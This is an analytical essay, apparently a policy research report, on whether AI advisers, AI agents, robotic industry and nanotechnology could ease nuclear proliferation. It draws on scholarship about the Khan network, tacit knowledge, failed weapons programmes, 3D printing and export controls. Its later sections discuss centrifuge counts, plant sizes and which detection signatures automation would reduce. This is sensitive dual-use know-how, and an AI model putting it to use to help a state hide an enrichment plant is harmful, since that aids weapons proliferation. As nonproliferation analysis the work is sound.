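Montgomery, a political scientist, doubts that AI will do much to spread nuclear weapons. In a 2025 essay, he argues that new technologies have little net effect on the contest between states that want the bomb and states that try to stop them, because each of the four stages he identifies in a technology's spread meets resistance.

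| Stage | What happens | What limits the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users gain access to a technology | Export controls, cyber security, sabotage, monitoring and regulation |
| Adoption | They put it into production or wide use | Missing tacit knowledge, complexity, an unsuitable industrial base, too little money or experience |
| Integration | They change their existing systems to make use of it | Complicated systems, bad governance, weak motives, dependence on foreign parts |
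| Stabilisation | Other states try to contain or reverse the spread | Stronger norms, arms control, confidence-building, and ways for states to show that their use is civil |

A country that gains access to equipment may still be unable to use it. Equipment that depends on a supply of aluminium parts and precision engineers may not help a country that has neither, and trying to use it may even slow the country down. A programme can also fail later, when it has to integrate the new technology, for example by reorganising around centrifuges after being built around gaseous diffusion. These obstacles reinforce one another, since an export ban does the most harm where a country can't make the part itself. Montgomery adds that the governments that seek foreign help are often the least able to use it.

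He expects even a technology that works to have a small net effect because of stabilisation. Exporting states tightened their controls after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, and again after the exposure of A. Q. Khan's network. He expects a similar reaction if AI makes weapons much easier to build. This assumes that other governments notice in time and find something they can restrict.

### What Khan's customers received

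Montgomery tests his framework on the Khan network because technology transfer should have worked in that case. States passed on sensitive nuclear technology at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success, but Khan offered centrifuge designs, parts and suppliers together.

Urenco had abandoned the centrifuge design before Khan stole it, and his incomplete plans did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan had been working on a simpler centrifuge and had to change all its enrichment plans when it switched to Khan's. That helps explain why, by Kemp's estimate, Pakistan's design took six years instead of the usual two.

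Iran and Libya started with the same difficult centrifuge. According to Khan, both countries lacked the infrastructure, skilled workers and technical knowledge they needed. Iran recognised that the design was poor but could not test a centrifuge based on a new one until 2009. North Korea had more success, choosing the better of Pakistan's designs and probably making the parts itself by 2009, although its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium.

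Poor management caused some of the delay. Pakistan's uranium and plutonium programmes competed in ways that hurt both, and hardly anyone supervised Khan. Libya may have wanted a nuclear programme partly as something to bargain away.

The gap between six years and two reflects both the harm done by foreign help and the greater complexity of the machine Pakistan was attempting. Unlike stolen drawings, an AI adviser could answer engineers' questions. It might have pointed out that the drawings were inconsistent, or recommended staying with the simpler centrifuge, but it could not have made Pakistan's leaders choose that machine over Khan's. It could also have led to a repeat of Khan's mistake if inexperienced engineers had trusted a plausible but wrong answer and committed to a bad design.

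### Skill that blueprints leave out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to building nuclear weapons. If designers retired without training successors, later builders would have to reinvent much of the work.

Mackenzie and Spinardi's historical evidence includes two attempts to copy the American bomb, which they summarise in the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though British scientists had worked on the American project.

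Dennis adds a case from the United States in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal. The government opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. Its designers had full access to the written knowledge of the first laboratory, Los Alamos, but their first two tests still failed. They were deliberately trying unfamiliar designs, so inexperience was not the only cause.

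Most of this evidence concerns weapon design. The Soviet case is mixed, because much of the four years went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by the war. The record on basic centrifuges is more encouraging for a newcomer, since small teams in several countries built prototypes within a year or two. Producing fissile material still takes practical skill. Iraq bought a great deal of equipment abroad but needed time to learn to operate it.

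The amount of skill a task needs can also fall. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Later, manufacturers sold a machine that did the job, so users only had to learn to use the machine, and nobody had to write down everything the technician knew.

AI could contribute to this process, but its usefulness would vary with the kind of skill:

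- Some knowledge is merely unrecorded, such as the reason a designer preferred one part to another. A system that has learned a lot of general engineering could often work out a likely reason.
- Some comes from experience with one particular plant, and an AI system could learn it only from that plant's own data.
- Some is skill with the hands, which would require capable robots as well as good advice.

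The American weapon designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that their simulation programs did not remove the need for human judgement. Those programs calculated what a given design would do. Current AI systems can also suggest what to try next, so the interviews are weak evidence about whether AI could replace that judgement.

### Why later weapons programmes did worse

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans lists 17 projects in which a state decided to build a nuclear explosive. He finds that later programmes went more slowly than earlier ones, even though more technical knowledge was public. This suggests that technical knowledge was not the main obstacle.

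| Projects started | Number | Succeeded | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| 1970 to 2010 | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

Six of the later projects had failed when he wrote, and the outcome in Iran was still open. A lack of reactor experience does not explain the pattern, since most of the later states had run at least a research reactor for years before they started. The trend also contradicted expert predictions. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling expected that, within ten or fifteen years, even comparatively unindustrialised countries would not find bombs difficult to produce.

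Hymans warns that all such lists are unreliable, because states hide their programmes and scholars disagree about what counts as one. Still, the fall in the success rate is unlikely to be due to chance. If early and late projects had been equally likely to fail, the six failures, excluding Iran, would have had only about a 1% chance of all falling in the later group. The rise in the average time is less certain, because it is based on three successes and North Korea's 29 years account for much of it.

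He attributes this to management. Nuclear projects need many scientists and technicians who take pride in careful work, and leaders destroy that attitude when they interfere. Foreign Policy In Focus' *When Nuclear Weapons Programs Fail to Ripen* quotes his view that most recent rulers tried to motivate scientists through greed and fear. In states with weak protection for civil servants, officials learned to avoid attention, and technical decisions became political. A review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) draws the same lesson from his studies of Iraq, Yugoslavia and Argentina.

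Other scholars have reached related conclusions about states in which one ruler or his circle holds most of the power. Apart from military regimes, such states seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often, because they govern badly. Montgomery cites several of these scholars, including Braut-Hegghammer, whose book *Unclear Physics* (2016) examines the failures of Iraq and Libya.

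Bad management probably does not explain all six failures, because at least four have another possible explanation. Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007. The 1991 war interrupted Iraq before it had made enough material for one bomb. Montgomery attributes Brazil's limited effort to weak motivation, and Libya's motivation was also doubtful. Two reviewers of Hymans's book raised similar doubts in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013). Gaurav Kampani was not convinced that meddling leaders had caused the failures, and Matthew Fuhrmann wanted Hymans to pay more attention to rival explanations.

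Hymans's 17 years and Kemp's average of about two measure different things. Kemp counted only the development of a centrifuge. Hymans counted from a government's decision to build a bomb, usually until its first successful test, so his figure includes building the plant, making the material and designing the weapon. Kemp's list also includes Japan, the Netherlands and Sweden, while most of the later weapons projects were in developing countries, often under dictators. The same machine could be much harder for a badly run state to develop than for a well-run one.

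Kemp also sees running a research programme as the remaining hard part, but he told MIT News that weak institutions would hold back only a small subset of future proliferators. He added that technical barriers can make those weaknesses worse. If so, AI that simplified the engineering would help a badly run programme even if its management didn't improve, because its managers would have fewer difficult tasks to handle.

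Montgomery's framework suggests worse prospects for such a programme, since the states that most need help are least able to absorb it. The Khan case does not settle the disagreement, because Khan's customers imported a more difficult machine than they might have developed themselves. Their troubles are therefore poor evidence about a technology that makes the work easier. The DNA-copying machine is a closer comparison, and it helped laboratories that had no gifted technician.

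### The argument that AI is different

Allison and Herzog reply to Montgomery that his historical cases involved specialised hardware, which a state had to obtain and learn to use specifically for its nuclear programme. General-purpose AI spreads for commercial reasons, they argue, so a state will probably already have people skilled in using it. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the country's military drone operations.

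Companies make their models good at mathematics, programming and scientific reasoning because customers will pay for these abilities. A model sold for spreadsheets or drug discovery may therefore be useful in weapons work, even though its developer didn't intend that. Allison and Herzog think that AI can automate the transfer of tacit knowledge, and that states once deterred by the complexity of building a bomb may come to see it as feasible.

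This answers Montgomery well on the spread of AI itself, which needs no smuggling network or special training programme, but less well on enrichment. A state full of experienced AI users still has to adopt the centrifuge and organise a programme around it. Ukraine's drone racers had practised flying drones, which was the skill the army needed. People who use AI every day in offices and laboratories have had no comparable practice at running an enrichment plant.

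Montgomery's case also has a gap, because he does not examine AI as a source of expertise. His short discussion of AI is mostly about finding secret programmes and about disinformation that might hide them, though he briefly mentions that AI could speed up the prototyping of centrifuge parts. He therefore bases his expectation of a small net effect mainly on older technologies, none of which could answer an engineer's questions or plan the next month's work.

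Both sides accept that there are physical limits. Allison and Herzog write that throughput and materials would constrain a programme even if it had superintelligent design tools. They treat AI as a tool that people use and leave autonomous AI out of their analysis. An AI system that managed the programme would affect different obstacles.

### If AI agents ran the programme

An AI agent could in principle set schedules, assign work, check results and decide what to test next. It could therefore directly address the organisational weakness that Hymans and Kemp describe, whereas an AI adviser could help only if managers listened to it.

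| Obstacle | Historical example | Effect of an AI adviser | Effect of AI agents in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Gaps in Khan's plans | Could fill many of them | Could also learn from the plant's own data |
| Bad management | Rivalry between Pakistan's two programmes | Small, unless managers take the advice | Potentially large, if leaders delegate |
| Politics | Libya's uncertain motives | Little, though a bomb may look more feasible | Much the same |
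| Physical work and waiting | Months of running centrifuges | Little | Limited without automated industry |

Allison and Herzog note that even the best models of 2025 had not removed the need for human review in complex, high-stakes work, citing a study that evaluated language models in conversations with patients. The study is useful evidence of unreliability, but it tested a much smaller task, since a medical consultation takes minutes and a nuclear programme lasts for years.

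Success on long software projects would be more relevant, because it would show that an agent can keep to a plan, remember earlier decisions and recover from mistakes. But software gives unusually fast feedback, since an agent can often run its code and find out within minutes whether it works. Centrifuges have to spin at high speed for months, and some faults can take that long to appear. An agent could therefore be excellent at software and still have had little practice with the slow, expensive mistakes of an industrial plant.

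Waiting also limits how much time agents could save. Suppose a two-year development programme consists of 12 months of design and coordination and 12 months of waiting for parts and test results. Agents that did the design and coordination ten times faster would shorten the programme to just over 13 months, and infinitely fast agents would shorten it to 12. Shortening it further would require getting parts sooner or running more tests at once, which depends on how quickly factories can supply the machines.

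AI agents may improve a great deal during a programme, so their reliability at the start is a poor guide to their reliability over the whole programme. In their fastest scenario, which they treat as an upper bound, Allison and Herzog assume that capabilities start out doubling every seven months, as they say some AI capabilities have done. If that pace lasted through a two-year programme, capabilities would grow about elevenfold. In their middle scenario, with a doubling time of 25 months, they would almost double. A government could start by using agents as assistants and hand over more of the management later.

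Political leaders would remain a problem even if the agents were reliable. An AI agent has no career, salary or family, so a ruler could not demoralise it with the threats and bribes that Hymans describes. But he could still overrule it, change the goal every year or cut off funding. Officials would still control budgets, land and uranium. Those who feared punishment could report that a broken machine was working, and the agent would plan badly from false reports, however well it reasoned. Automatic sensors would make it harder to lie about some things, but only if officials let the agent use them.

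The ruler would also have to trust the system. Dennis notes that if Khan had delivered a complete weapons complex to Libya, the country would have depended on its supplier for the skills to use it, and that someone could have wrecked the programme by sabotaging the equipment. A state that relied on a foreign company's AI would run similar risks, since the company could withdraw access or notice what the state was doing. The state could avoid much of that dependence by running a model on its own computers, but it might still worry that somebody had tampered with the model.

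Michael Chase, another reviewer in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, infers from Hymans's research that well-governed states such as Japan and South Korea would build a bomb fastest if they decided to. AI agents that could organise a programme well would make the most difference to states that lack good organisation, but on Hymans's account the rulers of those states are also the most likely to interfere in technical decisions.

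## Could general-purpose robotic industry build the equipment?

Even a perfectly managed programme needs equipment, which people now make in specialised workshops at home or abroad. If robots could do any factory job, a state might make centrifuges in the same plants as its cars and washing machines. Several researchers have estimated how fast such an industry could grow, but growth rates are little help in judging whether it could make this particular equipment.

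### From directed workers to robot factories

The best-known account is *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar for Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They call the note rough and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. The note divides the industrial explosion into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch each job and advise them. The system could also coordinate whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect this stage to come first because it needs better AI but not better robots. They estimate that physical output might double if ordinary workers became as productive as the best, triple if ordinary firms were run as well as the best, and double again if office workers moved to manual jobs. Together, these gains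 would multiply output by twelve, which they round to about ten.

Ten times the effective labour would produce less than ten times the goods if the machinery stayed the same. In a common textbook model, output rises with labour to the power of about 0.6, so a tenfold rise would increase output about fourfold. The better-run firms in the estimate may also owe part of their lead to newer equipment or an easier market, which advice alone would not provide.

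In the second stage, robots replace human workers. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for more robots and factories, until the whole network could reproduce without human labour. No single robot would have to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time of the robot population in two ways.

One method compares the value of what factories produce with the value of their physical capital. In 2022, American manufacturing produced about half the value of its physical capital, so replacing that capital with its own output would take about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The other method asks how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did the work of six people, each paid $40,000 a year, would do $240,000 worth of work a year and cover its price in five months. Including the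 cost and construction time of new factories raises the estimate to one or two years, and removing the cost of human brainwork lowers it to about one year.

The main text puts the doubling time for robot numbers at about a year, while the appendix puts it at "a few years". Growth would then speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. Based on the record of other industries, the note estimates that robot numbers would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, robot numbers would rise about 500-fold in a little over five years.

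The third stage, nanotechnology, would use machines built on an atomic scale, and the case for it is much weaker.

### How fast an economy could copy itself

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts whose first part was revised in May 2026, tests the second stage against official statistics. It uses American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, along with figures for the equipment each sector owns and how quickly that equipment wears out. It then calculates how fast the economy could grow if all its output went into expanding production.

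Let x be a list of what each sector produces in a year. The sectors use up Ax of this as inputs, such as the steel that goes into cars. Another Dx replaces worn-out equipment. Producing x also requires a stock of equipment Bx, and if every sector grows at the rate g, the economy has to add gBx to that stock each year. With no household consumption and no foreign trade, output must cover all three:

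x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The value of g that solves this with every sector producing something is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest the economy can sustain.

An economy whose only product is a machine shows how this works. Suppose that each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of inputs and requires a dollar's worth of machines, which lose 5 per cent of their value each year. That leaves 55 cents for additional machines, so the economy grows at 55 per cent a year and doubles in about 15 months (the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the growth rate).

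The series starts with free labour and adds complications one at a time. The table converts its growth rates into doubling times.

| Assumption added | Staffed day and night, with normal stoppages | Running every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy become dearer | 12 months | 7 months |
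| Building and delivery take time | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume some of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

The calculation assumes no technical progress beyond what full automation requires, so someone who expects AI to speed up research rapidly would consider it conservative. It also describes an economy already reorganised for growth, with machinery up from about 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent and construction up from under 5 per cent to nearly 20 per cent. A later part of the series finds that the United States would need several years to make that change with present methods.

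Fuel is a more serious constraint than metal ores. Building enough capital to make the economy four times larger would use up most of the recoverable oil. An economy that ran on solar power and batteries would double in about a year and a half, compared with 11 months for one that kept using fossil fuel at today's cost.

The strongest objection is to the assumption of full automation. Most economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth, and the series replies that they are implicitly predicting that machines will not take over all the work. If one essential task in a hundred still needed a person, the supply of people for that task would eventually limit how much the other ninety-nine could produce. The calculation therefore makes a good case that raw materials and building times would not prevent rapid growth, but it leaves open whether machines will ever do all the work.

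The two estimates also support each other less than they appear to. Davidson and Hadshar thank Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the comparison of factory output with factory value, and the series grew out of earlier work by Arnscheidt and others. Both estimates start from similar American data on capital and make the same assumption about labour, so if that assumption is wrong, both fail.

### Robots and factories in 2026

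Industry is still well short of the second stage. Forethought reported in May 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, at a cost of $30,000 to $150,000 each, and that the world's total number of robots of all kinds had most recently taken six years to double. A year later, *The AI Industrial Explosion* put the cost of a humanoid robot in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, which it attributed to small production numbers and a lot of custom engineering. Its main calculation assumes $30,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times more than assumed, the doubling time rises from 11 months to about 18, without allowing for delays or consumption.

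Tesla hopes to eventually sell its Optimus robot for less than $20,000, though the series says it is unclear whether the company can do so soon. The series also says that current robots may lack dexterity and intelligence, but predicts that advanced AI will easily solve both problems. That may be true of intelligence, but dexterity also depends on hands, sensors and practice, and Davidson and Hadshar point out that data on physical tasks are expensive to collect.

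Automation built for one purpose is further ahead than general-purpose robotics. The Chinese uranium mine that opened in 2025 runs largely by remote control, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Both show what good organisation and specialised machinery can achieve, but neither facility could switch freely to making other products.

The small number of robots today is weak evidence about when an industrial explosion might happen. Both estimates count from when machines can do physical work as well as people, and robot numbers could stay low until shortly before then. Better evidence would be a factory that began making unfamiliar products without people redesigning its production line each time.

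### Why export controls depend on scarcity

Export controls hold back a weapons programme by making certain goods hard to get. Volpe and Kroenig (2015), in *3-D Printing the Bomb?*, compare building a bomb to solving a giant jigsaw puzzle in which collecting the pieces is one of the hardest tasks. Scarcity slows the programme and gives other governments a chance to notice its attempts to buy or make the pieces.

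Exporting countries' control lists cover some finished parts, some materials, some of the machines that make the parts, and the technical information needed to use them. Under catch-all controls, governments can also block unlisted goods if they suspect that the buyer wants them for a weapons programme. These controls work best for goods with few uses, because an official can reasonably ask why a customer needs one.

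A factory that could make almost anything would undermine export controls on parts, because the parts would never have to cross a border. Exporting countries would have to control the robots, machine tools and software instead, which would have many innocent buyers. These countries could either require licences for a large share of ordinary trade, at great cost, or let most of it through and miss the rare buyer with a secret programme.

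According to Kemp, export controls already do little to restrict simple centrifuges, so losing those controls would make only a limited difference for many states. General-purpose factories would matter more for high-performance machines and for countries with little industry today.

Those countries would have to import their first robotic factory, and probably the AI to run it. Exporters could refuse the sale or attach conditions, but this would be a much weaker check than the present system, in which a government has to buy hundreds of unusual parts and any of the suppliers might become suspicious. A government could buy a robotic factory once, for ordinary reasons, and decide years later to make nuclear equipment with it.

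### What became of the 3D-printing predictions

In November 2015, the analysts Volpe and Kroenig made a similar prediction about 3D printing. A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital file, so one machine can produce many different shapes. Volpe and Kroenig warned that a country with a printer and the right files could make many specialised nuclear parts quickly, cheaply and with little skill, perhaps before anyone noticed. They acknowledged that this had not yet happened and urged governments to act before it did.

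Nelson (2015), in *The Truth About 3-D Printing and Nuclear Proliferation*, replied a month later that ordinary weapons were the more immediate danger. A Texas group had already posted files for a printable handgun, and people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times before the group took them down. Nelson argued that nuclear parts were much harder to make, because export controls already covered important materials, whether solid or powdered, and printed parts needed extensive skilled finishing. She still considered the nuclear problem real, and endorsed a proposal by Grant Christopher, a researcher at King's College London, to control the types of printer that mattered most.

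*Use of 3D Printing to Bypass Nuclear Export Controls* (Christopher, 2016) proposed a study of how likely anyone was to use commercial printers for this purpose. *Is Three-dimensional (3D) Printing a Nuclear Proliferation Tool?*, which Robert Kelley wrote for SIPRI in 2017, concluded that in most cases printing offered no advantage to an armed group or even a state. A printed part can match a drawing exactly and still differ in its material properties from one that has been cast, forged or machined, and anyone trying to make a bomb would still need starting materials that are hard to obtain. SIPRI also judged it unlikely that the spread of printing would generally reduce the skill needed to make arms.

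Hoffman and Volpe (2018), in *Internet of Nuclear Things*, still thought printing could challenge the main controls on nuclear technology over the next decade. Two months later, Volpe and Christopher helped chair an expert workshop in Berlin. The organisers' summary, the Stanley Foundation's *Additive Manufacturing and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2018), called the nuclear risks "mostly theoretical at this point". For most of the parts studied, printing could not compete with ordinary methods on cost, speed, safety or performance. One participant said that developing a new printed metal part could take several years. Participants expected printing to change which skills manufacturers needed, not to make skill unnecessary.

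Events since then have mostly supported the critics. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (October 2023) still described the nuclear danger as a possibility for the coming years. *Additive Manufacturing of Conventional Military Equipment* (Grand-Clément and Reinertsen, 2026), a primer for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports that armed forces mainly print parts, not whole weapon systems. Printing is still slow for mass production, the quality of metal parts varies, and advanced work requires scarce skills. Nelson's warning about ordinary weapons has held up better, since armed groups in Myanmar now print firearms and drone parts.

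A secret success would not appear in public evidence, and the decade that Hoffman and Volpe had in mind runs until 2028. Even so, the claim that 3D printing needs little skill has held up poorly in open industry, where firms had strong reasons to make it true. AI might change this. At a meeting held by UNIDIR (2026), experts cautioned against overstating what printers can do but said that AI was lowering the skill required for materials, machines and software.

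The Berlin workshop found that exporting countries had discussed several proposals for controlling printers but agreed on none, because it was hard to define the dangerous machines without also restricting harmless ones. In September 2024, almost nine years after Volpe and Kroenig's warning, the United States imposed controls on metal-printing equipment (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies*, 2024). Printing developed slowly enough that the delay did little obvious harm, but a robotic industry that doubled every year would grow more than 400-fold in the same time.

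The precedent is also weaker than it looks because a printer performs only one kind of manufacturing. Critics could point to the other work a finished part requires, but a general robotic industry would do that work too.

| Obstacle for 3D printing | Would it hold back a general robotic industry? |
|---|---|
| Slow at mass production | No, because the industry could use faster methods |
| Parts need finishing on other machines | No, because it would have those machines |
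| Designers and operators need scarce skills | Only while AI and robots lack them |
| Special starting materials are hard to get | Yes, unless it could make them too |
| Quality varies and defects can stay hidden | Yes, until it could measure them reliably |
| A new part may take years to develop | Partly, because tests take time even when design is fast |

Automated precision machine tools may be a closer comparison. Factories have used them for decades, and they can make a far wider range of strong metal parts than a printer can. Volpe's later article, *Dual-use Distinguishability* (2019), observes that the maturing of these tools had "little observable impact" on relations between states with nuclear programmes. But the tools could have made enrichment easier while most governments still chose not to build weapons.

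### A large economy can still lack a part

Too little industrial output will seldom stop a state from building the equipment, because the equipment's value is tiny by industrial standards. American manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022. At that rate, it took about four minutes to produce $20 million, Kemp's low estimate for a small enrichment plant. Iran installed thousands of centrifuges without explosive industrial growth.

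Generality is the range of different things an industry can make, and a larger industry isn't automatically more general. North Korea makes centrifuges despite its small, poor economy. Japan has one of the world's largest and most sophisticated manufacturing sectors, but almost all of its centrifuges eventually broke.

The input-output calculation cannot measure generality, because it sorts millions of products into 398 sectors and counts them in dollars. Within a sector, it treats a dollar's worth of one machine as interchangeable with a dollar's worth of any other. An economy could therefore double its machinery output every year by making more bulldozers and still be unable to make a particular instrument.

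Three kinds of shortage could hold up a factory that otherwise seemed able to make anything:

- **Materials.** A workshop that can shape a metal perfectly may have no way to produce that metal to the required purity or strength. Making it can take a separate industry with its own ores, furnaces and years of experience.
- **Precision.** Machines pass on their own errors to the things they make. Getting beyond those errors takes better machines, or a way to detect and correct the errors during production.
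- **Measurement.** Some defects are invisible from outside and appear only when a part fails in use. A factory that cannot find them may produce thousands of bad parts before anyone knows.

Trade normally fills such gaps. The growth calculation treats a national economy as self-sufficient, which is a fair approximation for a very large economy but a poor one for a small state, a company or a single industrial site. A site that consistently imported 5 per cent of what it needed, by value, and doubled in size every year would see its imports grow 32-fold in five years. Exporters could slow the whole site by restricting a few of those imports, if they knew which ones mattered and nobody else would sell them.

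AI could widen the range of things an industry can make. It might design a missing process, diagnose a bad batch or plan the many steps from crude machines to accurate ones. Every industrial country has gone through some version of those steps, but each takes time for building and testing.

Basic centrifuges could probably be built by a less versatile robotic industry than this discussion might suggest, because a producer can make up for poor performance by building more machines. Suppose a factory made 500 machines like Iran's most basic model in its first year. At a constant rate, it would need almost eleven years to make the 5,400 required for one significant quantity a year. If its output doubled every year, it would need about three and a half years. However, the industry would first have to learn to make a centrifuge that works.

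An industrial explosion would help most once a producer has a working design and wants thousands of copies. A country that still lacks a critical material or cannot tell good parts from bad would gain much less, however large its factories became. For plutonium, growth would similarly help with heavy construction, since a growing economy would have plenty of concrete, steel and pumps.

### Manufacturing atom by atom

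Davidson and Hadshar describe a nanotechnology stage in which tiny machines would build almost any structure that physics allows. Other writers call this atomically precise manufacturing. It would remove many problems with both precision and materials, because a machine that could put every atom in its intended place would leave few defects.

The main argument that machines could double this quickly comes from biology. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought infer that artificial machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Organisms show that matter can copy itself quickly, but they make only their own kinds of tissue. Davidson and Hadshar accept that bacteria may be too simple to lead to complex machines, and that fruit flies may be too weak and limited.

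They also extrapolate from past reductions in manufacturing costs. Their calculation gives a final doubling time of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the rate of learning. This range is so wide that the calculation is poor evidence for any of these figures.

Making industrial equipment this way would first require machines that can position atoms of many elements, including ones that living cells hardly use, with very few errors over an enormous number of steps. The machines would also have to copy themselves, because a small number of atomic-scale machines would take far too long to make anything visible. Their products would then have to join into large objects that withstood heat, stress and wear. No existing factory comes close to doing all of this, so forecasts of nuclear proliferation should give the idea little weight.

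Even if atomic-scale manufacturing fully succeeded, it would rearrange atoms without changing their nuclei. It could not turn uranium-238 into uranium-235 or make plutonium, which requires neutrons. In principle, atomic-scale machines might sort uranium atoms one at a time by mass, avoiding the effort that existing methods waste on atoms that need no sorting. The 6 tonnes of natural uranium needed for one significant quantity contain about 1.5 × 10²⁸ atoms. To sort them in a year, the machines would have to handle nearly 500 billion billion atoms every second. If each machine could sort a billion atoms a second, the job would take about 500 billion machines.

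## Could a small automated plant be found?

A secret enrichment plant has five broad kinds of signature: emissions, heat and power use, buildings, flows of material, and purchases. How automation would affect each signature depends on whether that signature grows with the plant's output, inefficiency, or dependence on outside suppliers.

| Signature | What makes it grow | Likely effect of automation |
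|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Output, leaks and accidents | Lower if the plant runs more reliably |
| Heat and power | Output and inefficient machines | Slightly lower, from an already low level |
| Buildings | Output and inefficient machines | Lower with better machines, higher with many poor ones |
| Material flows | Output | Much the same, or higher if the uranium comes from poor rock |
| Purchases | Dependence on outside suppliers | Lower for parts, higher for robots and their supplies |

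The last column is a judgement, since nobody has built such a plant.

### Emissions

Enrichment is very hard to hide from inspectors who are already inside the building, so their harder problem is knowing which building to visit. Once inside, they wipe surfaces and send the samples to laboratories, which can tell from tiny particles whether anyone has enriched uranium there. The 2005 US National Academies study *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* judges it highly likely that such samples would expose any significant enrichment or reprocessing. Samples have revealed particles of highly enriched uranium at an Iranian centrifuge plant and plutonium at North Korea's reprocessing plant.

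Air sampling can help find a plant that separates plutonium, because reprocessing spent fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas. In 1999 an IAEA expert group estimated that samplers could detect the gas more than 100 km downwind in stable weather. The group considered a million square kilometres of the Middle East and concluded that 26 sampling stations would probably detect a reprocessing plant in the parts most able to support one.

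The same group expected a centrifuge plant making 25 kg of HEU a year to release between 0.01 and 1 gram of it. Even if the plant released 1 gram, 26 stations could cover only a tiny fraction of the area. Wood and colleagues likewise estimated that a centrifuge plant's emissions could be detected from no more than a few kilometres away, so detecting them is of little use to searchers who don't already know roughly where the plant is.

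These release estimates came from established commercial plants. The National Academies expect an inexperienced state, or one in a hurry, to release more. AI that prevented breakdowns would remove some chances to detect the plant, although a new plant run by untested machines might have more accidents at first.

Centrifuges need uranium hexafluoride, a gas made in conversion plants. Leaking gas reacts with moisture in the air to form uranyl fluoride, a dust that comes only from uranium processing. In *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, Kemp (2008) suggested looking for conversion plants because this dust might make them easier to find than the centrifuges they supply, but said the idea needed more research.

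Ten years later, he was still hoping to develop a suitable detector. MIT News' *Explained* describes his proposal for cheap, sealed sensors spread around a country like small weather stations. If one detected the dust, weather data might help trace it to a few buildings, which inspectors could then ask to enter. But Kemp's review, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), found that nobody had deployed a robust detection system, and concluded that long-term verification would have to rely on methods other than environmental sensing.

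### Heat, power and buildings

Infrared satellites could detect the waste heat of a plutonium production reactor, according to the National Academies. A centrifuge plant making ten significant quantities of HEU a year would use only about 300 kilowatts and cover roughly 10,000 square metres, similar to the power use and size of many large shops and factories.

Wood and colleagues assume about five times as much power per square metre, but they compare this with an average food services building and still conclude that infrared imaging could not detect it. Gaseous diffusion plants use far more power and were much easier to detect. In *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites* (2001), Adam Bernstein tested the method on archived images of a gaseous diffusion plant in Ohio.

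The motors that spin centrifuges also emit electromagnetic radiation. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, modelled how the radiation's strength would vary with distance and plant size, and the background noise that could interfere with detection.

Better machines make these signatures smaller. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* warns that more powerful centrifuges would let Iran use smaller secret sites that are easier to hide. Automated mass production could make the signatures larger if it led a producer to settle for thousands of poor machines. On the National Academies' figures, one significant quantity a year takes about 1,000 centrifuges and 1,000 square metres. The same output would take about 5,400 of Iran's most basic centrifuges and, at the same spacing, about 5,400 square metres, or three-quarters of a football pitch.

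Kemp called detecting a secret centrifuge programme "enormously difficult", partly because of these weak signals. In the passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, he wrote that a plant for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria. Customs records might not reveal the plant either, since export controls do little to restrict the basic machine.

### Uranium and purchases

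The flow of uranium is harder to shrink because it depends on how much HEU the plant makes. The National Academies say satellites can easily identify mining and milling. Satellites help less in a country that already gets uranium from a fertiliser plant, since there may be no new mine to see.

Uranium flow matters more for detection as production grows. By Kemp's gymnasium estimate, enough modern centrifuges for 100 weapons a year would fit on about three acres, but they would still need some 600 tonnes of uranium. The supply chain could therefore be conspicuous even if the enrichment plant were small.

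A producer must buy whatever it can't make for itself. The National Academies say that movements of special equipment and materials, especially imports, are a valuable clue to which buildings deserve attention. A state that built basic centrifuges from ordinary goods would already leave fewer such clues, and one whose factories could make better centrifuges would leave fewer still. Automation probably reduces this signature more than any other.

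### What gave past programmes away

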